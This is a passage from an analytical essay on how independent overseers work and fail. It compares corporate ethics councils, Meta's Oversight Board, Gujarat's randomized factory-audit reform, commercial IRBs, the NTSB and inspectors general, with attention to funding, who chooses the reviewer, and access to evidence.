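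If *V* is 50 and *q* is 30 per cent, the members would raise a problem worth 20 but keep quiet about one worth 10. Members have more reason to hold back now when they expect their council to do more good later.

The public record supports this argument less than one might expect. Axon's board asked the company in its first report to give up a whole category of products. DeepMind Health's reviewers asked harder questions about ownership in their second year than in their first. Their chairman, Julian Huppert, was about to step down, so he had little to lose if the panel was closed (*V* was small), but most of his colleagues were staying on. The chance that criticism would lead to closure, *q*, may also have been small, because both companies had advertised their advisers' independence and would have looked foolish closing the body the week after a critical report.

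But published criticism cannot settle the matter, because outsiders don't know what the members chose to leave out. When Axon's board opposed the drone pilot but also set conditions for running it, the members may have been compromising to keep their influence, or they may equally have been giving sensible advice to a company that was free to ignore their vote. Councils that never object also attract little attention, so the well-known ones are a biased sample. A better test would be to submit the same deliberately flawed product plan to several councils, some of them protected from closure, and count how many objected.

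### Resigning in public

Members with no formal powers can still resign. A company can attribute one resignation to that person's temperament, but it is harder to dismiss most of the members leaving together and explaining why. At Axon, the nine members' earlier vote had not prevented the announcement of the drone project, but the project stopped as they left.

But members can do this only once. The nine had no access to Axon's engineers after June 2022. In a January 2023 report on Taser drones, they called for accuracy and safety thresholds and insisted that a human should make any decision to use force. That April, according to The Markup, Axon said it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon told The Markup that the armed drone was still at an early stage and not for sale. It had also taken the old board's reports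 off its website, although the Policing Project kept copies on its own site.

Axon also returned to face recognition, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of its body cameras that use it. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reports that as many as 50 officers wore the cameras and that the police had flagged 6,341 people. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado, that he was worried about the lack of public debate, testing and expert vetting. Axon had never promised to avoid face recognition for ever, and the technology may have become much more accurate since 2019. The old board had set conditions for reconsidering it, but was no longer there to check whether they had been met.

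Threatening to resign may therefore be more useful than resigning, because members who only threaten to leave keep their access. The threat has to be believable, and Axon's pay of $15,000 a year was probably not enough to make a law professor or a former police chief stay. Members also need to be free to say why they are leaving. Axon's confidentiality agreement covered products still in development, so the company made it easier for the nine to explain their resignations when it announced the school drones.

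### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made its overseer harder to close. Its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations. The board issued more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75 per cent of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

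Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already put in, but the trust does not require it to put in more. In 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts, and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had also been referring fewer cases to the board.

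Meta then agreed in May 2026 to provide more funding to keep the board running through 2028, as one of the board's co-chairs announced (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Meta did not disclose the amount, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, but MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts it at $13 million. Meta also promised to keep referring difficult cases and to respond publicly to recommendations. Meta can't close the board as quickly as Google closed its council, but it can let the board's funding run out.

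Uncertain funding has not obviously made the board timid. It criticised Meta's approach to fact-checking before the renewal, and a week afterwards it raised "due process concerns" about how the company bans accounts, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) complained about Meta's treatment of political accounts in the United States and Brazil. They added that Meta had still not published measures of how well its election safeguards work, which the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

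The board's narrow remit may help explain why Meta tolerates this. The board's criticism concerns how the company moderates posts, and Meta can usually respond by restoring an account or rewriting a rule. The board has no say over whether Meta launches a product, which is the kind of question that ended Axon's board.

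## Who pays and who chooses the reviewer

Meta can weaken its Oversight Board by putting less money into the trust that funds it. For any oversight body, it matters how large the budget is, who provides it and who chooses the reviewer. A government could tax every factory in a state, put the money in a fund and assign each factory an auditor at random. The factories would still pay for their own audits, but none could hire a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

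### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these questions comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

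Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since factories paid less than a proper audit cost. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

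The researchers worked with the regulator on a reform covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed about half the factories under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
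4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had the same colleges visit a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors or giving the regulator the results.

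Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while repeat checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The repeat checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to invent a figure just below the limit than to measure the real one.

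The table gives the results for all pollutants together, calculated from the study's estimates for the end of the second year.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | Factory | Central pool |
| Usual fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
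| Readings above the limit, according to repeat checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |

Dividing the auditors' figure by the checkers' gives a rough detection rate of 35 per cent under the old system and 86 per cent under the reformed one. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because an auditor who wrongly reported a violation would offset one who hid a real one.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Much of this came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because a factory slightly over the limit was unlikely to face serious penalties even if its auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading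 exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was just above the limit.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Factories in the reformed system received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The reform also nearly doubled the usual fee, so it changed the size of the budget as well as its source.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Auditors could still attract work by being known as lenient if they were not assigned at random. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover laboratory tests would have good reason to skip them.

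When auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Some audit firms worked both at factories under the new rules and at factories that had hired them. These firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the reform did not succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

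Changing the source of the auditors' pay might have made little difference by itself. If factories had paid into a central pool but kept the right to pick their auditors, lenient auditors would still have won the most business. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer time the auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

### Commercial review boards

Much American medical research has an arrangement like Gujarat's old one. The drug company or university that wants a study approved usually chooses and pays the independent IRB that reviews it. These boards, which include the three in GAO's undercover test, are often called commercial IRBs.

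According to GAO, independent boards reviewed 25 per cent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021, when they overtook university boards. The pandemic may have exaggerated the latest rise, because many universities had suspended research. Independent boards make up only 2 per cent of American IRBs. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 per cent of the research that went to independent boards in 2021, or about 44 per cent of all the drug research in the data. Both have private-equity owners and grew by buying smaller boards.

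Drug companies helped drive this growth by paying for more trials and wanting quick answers. Federal agencies also encouraged researchers running a trial at many hospitals to use one board instead of one at each site, and since 2020 HHS has required this for much of the research it supports.

The HHS office that protects research subjects clarified that a university would not be liable under the federal research rules for violations by an outside board. Two experts and three IRBs told GAO that this made institutions more willing to send their reviews to outside boards. A university can therefore reduce its liability by using an outside board, even if that board is no better at recognising a dangerous study.

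### Shopping for approval

"IRB shopping" means taking a study to one board after another until one approves it. Suppose each board has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, and the boards err independently. A sponsor that can try five boards then has a 67 per cent chance of approval (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice the boards' mistakes would overlap, which would lower the figure, but the sponsor could also use each rejection to make the next application more persuasive.

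GAO's undercover investigators submitted a fake medical device to three ethics boards, and withdrew it from the two that objected. A real company could have done the same and used the third board's approval. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell each board about earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006 because it had too little evidence that shopping for a favorable board was a serious problem. Such evidence would be hard to find, since a sponsor that withdraws before a vote may leave no rejection on record.

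A company can also shop for a board without ever being rejected. If it runs dozens of trials a year, it may send more of them to the board that asks fewer questions. Reviewers can tell which decisions please a large client without being told. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to keep a client satisfied.

It is unclear whether the dominance of WCG and Advarra makes review boards more or less inclined to please sponsors. Sponsors have fewer boards to choose from, and a large company has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration can strengthen the incentive to protect a reputation, but point out that it has not reliably kept American auditors and credit-rating agencies honest. Each of the two IRB companies could also lose a lot of work if a major drug company moved to the other.

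### Whom the boards protect

University and hospital boards face a different criticism, that they protect their institutions more than research subjects. A university appoints its own board, earns grants from research, and fears lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of federal money. The serious faults that FDA inspectors found were most often poor minutes and missing written procedures. A board that wants to keep its university out of trouble therefore has good reason to get its paperwork right.

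IRB panels nearly always discuss the consent form but often neglect to compare risks with benefits, which would fit the idea that they protect the university. But a clear consent form also protects patients, and board members may concentrate on wording because they find it easier to judge than the chance of a harm such as liver damage.

Federal rules bar IRB members from taking part in the review of studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but don't require IRBs to manage the institution's own financial interests. GAO cites a 2015 survey in which a quarter of the academic IRB members who reported conflicts had still voted on studies affected by them.

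A commercial board has some advantages over a university IRB, because its members do not have to judge a colleague's work or worry about their own university's research income. Several of the independent boards that GAO interviewed bar members from owning shares in the company that runs the board and keep its sales staff out of meetings. The company's investors still profit when clients return, but a university has no comparable separation between a professor on the IRB and the rest of the faculty.

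Commercial boards are also faster. Two reported taking about three weeks from submission to approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. University boards often rely on unpaid professors who meet less often, so a study may spend much of those 18 weeks waiting, and the commercial boards' speed may not be the sign of haste that critics see in it. Some of the extra time does go into examining the study, because universities may also try to improve its scientific design.

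Independent boards can also specialise. A board that reviews hundreds of similar trials should learn which side effects to ask about. One hospital told GAO that it might send later-stage drug trials to an independent board and keep its own researchers' studies in-house. But an outside board may know less about the place where the research happens. Only two of the six independent boards in GAO's sample routinely visited research sites, compared with four of the five boards attached to institutions. The attached boards did not make these visits when they reviewed studies for other institutions.

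Very little evidence supports the claim that commercial boards are no worse than the others. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7 per cent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 per cent of all inspections. The gap is small and may reflect only a few cases, and the inspections checked whether boards followed the rules rather than how well they protected research participants.

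Senator Warren's office (2023) took GAO's report as evidence that private-equity ownership had worsened conflicts of interest. GAO had recorded such concerns, but it had also heard that investment paid for better training and staff. It did not measure whether patients fared differently.

Researchers could use the Gujarat design to find out, by assigning studies at random to qualified boards, paying the boards from a common fund, and including deliberately flawed plans as the equivalent of repeat checks. The analogy isn't perfect, because whether a modest benefit justifies a painful procedure can't be measured like particles in smoke. Random assignment could also waste expertise. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning a reviewer for several years, so the reviewer has time to learn the client's business.

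### Who checks the boards

When clients choose their own boards, government inspections matter more, but they are rare. GAO found that the HHS office completed only 88 in the 12 years to 2021. Over that period, the FDA restricted the work of eight boards and the HHS office restricted none.

The agencies also relied partly on faulty data to choose where to inspect. They consider how many studies each board reviews, but one organisation with eight boards had entered their combined total for each one, so it appeared to review eight times as many studies as it did.

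GAO made four recommendations in 2023. It asked the two agencies to look for ways to measure effectiveness, the HHS office to correct the data, and each agency to assess every year whether it was inspecting enough boards. When the FDA did this assessment in 2024, it found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up fewer than 5 per cent of the boards it selected for inspection. Inspecting every IRB once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times the number the FDA was carrying out. It decided instead to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

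By December 2025 the FDA was writing this plan into its procedures, and GAO expected to close that recommendation after reviewing them. The HHS office had made less progress and was still developing a new way to choose boards for inspection and updating its registration system. It blamed staff cuts for part of the delay.

### Staff and money at the NTSB

Airlines can neither choose nor pay their investigator, the NTSB, but the agency has few people for its caseload. It requested $145 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), the same as the year before. It had 412 employees on 1 June 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024, because people had left during a federal hiring freeze. It expects more than 1,300 new accidents a year.

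Most of these accidents are minor and involve small aircraft, and the NTSB cannot send investigators to all of them. *Fly By*, an investigation by Featherston and Sterman for InvestigateTV, found that NTSB staff did not travel to about 22 per cent of fatal aviation accidents between 2015 and 2023. The figure is about 15 per cent without the pandemic year of 2020, when staff did not travel to 77 per cent.

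When NTSB investigators do not go to the scene of an accident, the FAA or others do the work there. The NTSB still controls the inquiry, but it may later have to judge the FAA's conduct. FAA staff need less experience of accident investigation than NTSB investigators do. A shortage of money can therefore make an independent body depend on an organisation it may have to examine.

One such case was a crash near Buffalo, New York, in October 2020 that killed the lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece. Investigators examined the recovered wreckage about six weeks later, found no mechanical fault and concluded that Barnes had lost control for unknown reasons. His partner believes that people at the scene may have missed something. Joe Sedor, an NTSB official, told Featherston and Sterman that the agency had lost no information by staying away. Neither Sedor nor the partner can prove their view, because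 nobody can repeat the first day's search.

### Staffing and funding of inspectors general

Staffing varies enough among IG offices to allow a rough statistical test. *Federal Offices of Inspectors General* (Yuen, 2019) compares 40 offices over fiscal years 2016 to 2018, measuring staffing as the number of employees divided by the overseen agency's budget. Better-staffed offices did not produce more criminal charges or questioned spending per employee, though they may have recovered more money per employee.

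These figures suggest that extra staff increase an office's total output. If an office doubles its staff and each employee still produces the same amount, total output doubles. A fall in results per employee as staffing rose would be evidence against hiring. Yuen identified a most efficient range of about 1.4 to 27 employees per billion dollars of agency budget, but this range is so wide that it gives a legislature little guidance in setting a budget. His results are also correlations, and they measure output rather than detection.

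An oversight body can be publicly funded and still depend on the organisation it oversees for its money. In the autumn of 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds from CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, and a spokesman accused IGs of corruption and partisanship. CIGIE trains IG staff, organises their peer reviews and runs Oversight.gov, which collects their reports. That site and the websites of several IG offices went offline. The budget office released part of the money that November, after Republican senators Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley objected.

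The IG offices have their own budgets, so their audits could continue. But the President runs the agencies that IGs examine, and his budget office had cut off a service that Congress established for the IGs. The effects of a budget's size and its source are hard to separate here, since the council's budget shrank only because of who controlled the payments.

### Whether size or source matters more

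A second experiment in Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), tested size more directly. During the audit reform, the researchers doubled the rate at which the state's own inspectors visited a random group of factories. Those factories complied only slightly more often. The researchers blamed poor targeting, because the extra visits were random. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but the suspected worst offenders up to ten times. The researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

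The evidence for changing who chooses and pays the reviewer is therefore stronger than the evidence for a bigger budget, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The audit reform greatly improved the reports and reduced the worst pollution, but it did not clearly raise compliance either. A regulator free to choose where to carry out twice as many inspections might also have achieved more than the experiment did.

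The size of an overseer's budget mostly affects the share of problems it learns of, while the source of the budget mostly affects the share of those it records. Suppose an overseer learns of 40 per cent of problems and records 30 per cent of those, so that it detects 12 per cent overall. If a larger budget doubled the share it learned of, it would detect 24 per cent. If changing the funder and choosing reviewers at random led it to record 90 per cent of the problems it learned of, it would detect 36 per cent with its original budget.

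An overseer that is already candid but short of staff would gain more from a bigger budget than from a change in who chooses it. The NTSB probably fits that description, since more investigators could reach more crashes. The large commercial IRBs have money and staff, so a bigger budget would probably improve them less than ending their clients' power to choose which board reviews them.

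## Access to evidence and the power to compel it

Extra investigators would help the NTSB because the law lets them examine the wreckage, copy maintenance records and question mechanics. Without those rights, even an oversight body with a large staff would have to take the organisation's word for what happened.

### A ladder of access

An overseer's access to evidence can take four forms, which leave the overseen organisation with less and less control:

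- Submission: the organisation decides what to send, and the overseer reads it.
- Request: the overseer asks for particular documents or interviews, and the organisation supplies them.
- Entry: the overseer searches the records, questions the staff and examines the physical evidence itself.
- Preservation: a rule makes the organisation record or keep certain evidence before anyone knows that it will matter.

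An overseer has to know roughly what documents exist before it can request one. An auditor who has never heard of an engineer's memo won't ask for it, but may find it while searching the engineer's files. The power to enter and search is of little use if somebody has already shredded the memo, so some laws require organisations to keep evidence before any investigation begins.

| | Submission | Request | Entry | Preservation |
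|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Agency's reports and explanations | Documents from contractors and others, by subpoena if necessary | Agency's own records, by right | Federal law makes agencies keep records |
| NTSB | Companies' own analyses of the accident | Company documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Accident sites, wreckage, records and witnesses | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders |
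| IRB | Study plans, consent forms and progress reports | Researchers' answers to members' questions | May observe a study | Drug researchers must keep patients' records, mainly for government inspectors |
| Ethics council | Whatever the company presents | Whatever the company agrees to supply | Rare, though DeepMind Health's reviewers had experts test its data centre | None required by law |

IRBs rely mostly on what applicants submit. The board that approved GAO's fictitious device read that animal studies existed but never saw their results. Accident investigators' advantage is greatest in preserving evidence, because flight recorders are already collecting it before anything goes wrong.

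A recorder's usefulness to investigators depends on how much the rules require it to keep. When the door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, American rules required cockpit voice recorders to hold only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched the recorder off in time after the landing, and it recorded over the sound of the accident. That May, Congress required 25-hour recorders on airliners, with a deadline of 2030 for aircraft already in service.

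### Surveillance applications seen from two levels

Someone who reads only a document's text can miss serious flaws that a reader with the underlying files would see. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the FBI may secretly monitor suspected spies and terrorists under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Much like an IRB, its judges approve or refuse a plan in advance, relying on what the applicant has written, and only the government appears before them.

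In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later reviewed all four. His staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, Horowitz (2019) told a Senate committee that they had found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last.

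One of the facts the FBI left out was Page's history with another government agency. That agency had approved him as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about his dealings with certain Russian intelligence officers. The FBI knew this, and one of those dealings overlapped with facts in its case against him. A judge could hardly have noticed the omission, because an application doesn't show what has been left out of it.

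Page's case might have been exceptional, so the inspector general's auditors looked at other applications. FBI rules, known as the Woods Procedures, require agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. The auditors visited eight field offices and picked 29 applications from more than 700. The FBI could not find the file for four of them. Horowitz's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) reported apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting Extension Of Time* (2020) notes that four days later the court ordered the government to act on the memorandum.

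By the time the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) published its final audit in September 2021, the department had reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court, but considered only four of them material. More than 200 other apparent errors were statements that lacked support in the file, but officials found support elsewhere. Officials also told the court that many of the errors were typos or similarly small mistakes, according to press coverage that the department collected. The sample may also have been worse than average. Files were missing for 14 per cent of the sample, but missing or incomplete for less than 3 per cent of the more than 7,000 applications that the court approved between 2015 and early 2020.

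However, the second group of auditors chose to examine less evidence than the first. They compared each application with its Woods file and did not search the FBI's wider case records. This method can catch a wrong date or an unsupported claim, but it can't reveal that an agent left out something favourable to the suspect, which was among the worst faults in the Page applications. The count of four material errors could therefore be too low.

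The FBI and the Justice Department's lawyers had been running their own accuracy checks for years. They told field offices in advance which applications they would examine, so agents had time to collect the evidence. Even so, they recorded about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications whose reviews Horowitz's staff read. Nobody had classed any of these problems as material, and FBI headquarters had not analysed the results for patterns. The internal reviewers had enough access to see that something was wrong. Horowitz, as inspector general, also had a reason to add the problems up, and he reported the total outside the FBI.

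### The dispute over FBI records

The Page review depended on surveillance files and records about informants. A few years earlier, FBI lawyers had listed both among the kinds of information they might refuse to give the inspector general.

Before 2010, the Justice Department had not disputed its inspector general's right to see its records. The FBI had handed over highly sensitive files for reviews of the September 11 attacks and of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. In August 2010, the FBI refused a request for grand jury records, citing grand jury secrecy rules, according to a letter published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2014). FBI lawyers soon also objected to sharing wiretap and consumer credit information, and identified about ten further categories of information. Horowitz told Federal News Network that the FBI's legal position had changed, but no law or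 policy had.

Horowitz (2015), in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, wrote that his office then needed permission from the attorney general or the deputy attorney general to see the three disputed kinds of record. They could give it only if they decided that the review would help them manage the department. The disagreements slowed inquiries into information sharing before the Boston Marathon bombing, the botched gun-trafficking operation Fast and Furious, and retaliation against FBI whistleblowers. The office got the records it needed each time, sometimes after months.

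Other agencies were also resisting. In August 2014, 47 of the 72 federal IGs signed a letter to Congress that accused three agencies of refusing, delaying or restricting access, as Hudak and Wallack recount. The IG at the Department of Commerce had to abandon an audit because the department's lawyers thought it might be illegal to give him the records. IGs also complained about the Chemical Safety Board, an accident investigation board that was then trying to get documents from a drilling company.

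Congress tried to help in December 2014 by forbidding the Justice Department to use funds to deny its IG timely access, but the FBI kept to its legal position. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, largely sided with the FBI. Its opinion, *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015), concluded that the 1978 Act, which gives IGs access to "all records", did not override the separate laws protecting grand jury, wiretap and credit information. Under the opinion, officials could share such material in many of the IG's reviews, but not all.

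This was a defensible reading of conflicting laws. Perkins and Uriarte (2015), who testified for the FBI and the department, stressed that Congress had deliberately set detailed limits on disclosing this information because it is so sensitive. Grand jury secrecy protects witnesses, as well as suspects who are never charged. But the department let lawyers in its own Office of Professional Responsibility see grand jury records when they investigated misconduct by its attorneys. That office answers to the attorney general, so the department was evidently willing to share the material with a reviewer under his control. Horowitz also pointed out that more than 1,000 laws might restrict disclosure in some way. If each of them limited an IG's access, agencies could find a reason to withhold almost anything embarrassing.

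A later spending law opened the disputed records for the rest of one fiscal year, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General*. Congress settled the matter in December 2016 with the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*. An IG may now see all of an agency's records despite any other law, unless that law expressly names the inspector general and limits access. Most IGs, though not the Justice Department's own, must still ask the attorney general for grand jury material. The attorney general has 15 days to decide and can refuse only on listed grounds, such as danger to an undercover operation.

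The 2016 Act may have contributed to the findings about Page three years later, though the inspector general's office had eventually obtained the records it sought even during the dispute. The Act's main effect was probably to save time. For six years the FBI had held the files while the lawyers argued, so delay favoured the FBI. The Act also requires IGs to tell Congress when an agency restricts or significantly delays their access, which makes stalling more embarrassing.

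### How a subpoena works

Horowitz could not have subpoenaed the FBI. The U.S. Code requires inspectors general to use other procedures to get information from federal agencies. They can subpoena only other parties, such as contractors, hospitals and banks.

Congress has often given agencies the power to issue subpoenas. A Justice Department study counted about 335 separate grants of this power and described the one to inspectors general as the most significant single source of it.

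The agency issues the subpoena without asking a judge first. The recipient may comply, negotiate over the scope or refuse. The agency cannot punish a refusal, so it has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The judge generally asks whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is clear enough and whether the material is relevant. Judges do not usually require evidence that anyone broke the law. A recipient who defies the judge's order is in contempt of court and may face a fine or jail.

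Agencies usually win court cases over their subpoenas. Allison Lerner, then chair of the inspectors general's council, told senators that courts had declined to uphold an inspector general's subpoena in "very very few cases" (Government Executive, 2021).

Most IGs can compel documents but not testimony. This matters less for current employees, because the agency can discipline them for refusing to answer questions. But an official under investigation can retire and then decline an interview, and a contractor's staff don't have to give one either. Without those interviews, an IG may have documents showing that someone approved a payment but not why.

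In 2018 a House committee backed a bill to let all IGs compel testimony from contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees. According to *House Report 115-799*, three other IGs would review each proposed subpoena, and the IG seeking it would then notify the attorney general in case a forced interview disrupted a criminal investigation. The bill did not become law. Congress has given the power to a few IGs individually, including the one at the Department of Defense. The IG at Veterans Affairs received it under *38 U.S.C. § 312*, with an original expiry date of 30 September 2025.

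### Why a rarely used power can matter

The Defense Department's IG has been able to compel testimony since 2009. Federal News Network reported that the office had issued only three subpoenas under this power by the time other IGs were asking Congress for it. That count may understate how much IGs need the power, because a witness who knows that an IG can force an interview may agree to one voluntarily.

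Suppose that handing over a document would cost a company *D*, through lawsuits or lost sales, and that refusing would cost it *R* in bad publicity. If the overseer has no subpoena power, the company cooperates only when *D* is less than *R*. If the overseer does have it, a refusal also costs *L* in legal fees, and with probability *c* a court orders disclosure anyway. The company then cooperates when

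*D* < *R* + *L* + *cD*, or *D* < (*R* + *L*) / (1 − *c*)

If *R* is $2 million, *L* is $1 million and *c* is 90 per cent, the limit rises from $2 million to $30 million. The overseer would receive every document that costs the company an amount between those two limits without serving a subpoena.

Slow courts weaken the threat. If the company expects disclosure to do only half as much damage by the time it loses in court, the limit falls to 3 / (1 − 0.45), or about $5.5 million. A company may therefore resist even when it is almost certain to lose, if the case will take years.

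The small number of subpoenas does not prove that the threat works, because a timid IG would issue few too. Counts of the witnesses who refused interviews with the Defense Department's IG before and after 2009 would be more useful.

### Boeing after the door-plug accident

The U.S. Code lets the NTSB compel testimony and documents, but the board usually relies on companies to cooperate. Boeing's conduct after the door-plug accident tested that approach.

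Investigators wanted to know who had removed the panel at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and why nobody had put the bolts back. On 6 March 2024, two months after the accident, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the 25 people on the team that handled doors there. Boeing had given investigators some names earlier and supplied the full list that day. The board got the list without going to court. In the model's terms, Homendy's televised complaint had raised *R*. It probably also helped that both sides knew the board could issue a subpoena next.

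Neither publicity nor a subpoena could produce a record of the repair itself. Boeing said it had searched and found none. The factory's security cameras had filmed the work in September 2023, but Boeing normally kept footage for only 30 days. A week after the hearing, Homendy wrote to the committee that investigators still did not know who had done the work. The board could explain the accident because the panel showed that the bolts were missing, but it depended on people's memories for the rest.

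In June 2024 a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters, which the NTSB's rules forbid. This time the board responded within days. It stopped sharing investigative information with Boeing and announced that it would subpoena the company to appear at a public hearing in August. If the board had lacked the legal power to compel evidence, Boeing could have responded to the punishment by withholding it.

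### The Chemical Safety Board and Transocean

A subpoena is much less useful if the recipient can dispute the overseer's right to investigate. The Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial chemical accidents much as the NTSB investigates crashes, and it can also compel testimony and documents. In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting a major oil spill. When the board subpoenaed the rig's owner, Transocean, the company refused to comply fully.

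Transocean argued that the law let the board investigate accidents only at "stationary" sources, and that the rig was a vessel. It also argued that the accident was a marine oil spill, which Congress had left to the NTSB. The government replied that the rig was holding its position over the well when it exploded, and that the board was investigating the gas release that came before the spill. A federal judge ruled for the government in 2013. An appeals court agreed in September 2014, by two votes to one, more than four years after the explosion.

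The board published the first half of its report before that ruling and the rest in 2016. A commission appointed by President Obama had already published its own detailed account in January 2011, although it had no subpoena power because the Senate had not passed a bill to grant it. This comparison gives some support to the view that subpoenas are overrated, but few overseers can count on as much pressure as the commission could. It had the president behind it, and the companies it was questioning faced enormous public anger and a criminal investigation.

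Transocean challenged the board's jurisdiction, and a more precise statute might have prevented years of litigation. The NTSB's statute lists the types of accident it must investigate, so an airline would find it hard to argue that the agency lacked jurisdiction over a plane crash.

### Manufacturers in the investigation

The NTSB also gets evidence through its "parties", the manufacturers, airlines and unions that lend staff to an inquiry. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, said in a presentation that the board chooses parties for their expertise and excludes plaintiffs, lawyers and insurers. Parties must share information with one another and avoid speaking to the press about the accident. Only the FAA has a right to take part in aviation cases, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the board can remove any other party that breaks the rules.

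The arrangement lets a company that may have caused the accident help gather the evidence. In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study commissioned by the NTSB, the research organisation RAND warned that the parties have an inherent conflict of interest because many expect to be sued. RAND recommended that the board rely more on experts with no stake in the outcome, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

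The NTSB defends the party system as the only practical way to get detailed knowledge of a particular aircraft. Hart stressed that the agency's staff analyse the facts without the parties, and that any analysis a party submits goes into a public file. The parties' interests also often conflict, so an airline or a pilots' union has good reason to notice if a manufacturer steers investigators away from a design fault.

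The inquiry into USAir Flight 427 supports the board's defence. The Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people aboard. Boeing took part throughout the inquiry. It argued that the evidence did not prove a fault in the aircraft and suggested that the pilots might have caused the crash, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. In 1999 the NTSB concluded, despite Boeing's arguments, that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction from the one the pilots wanted.

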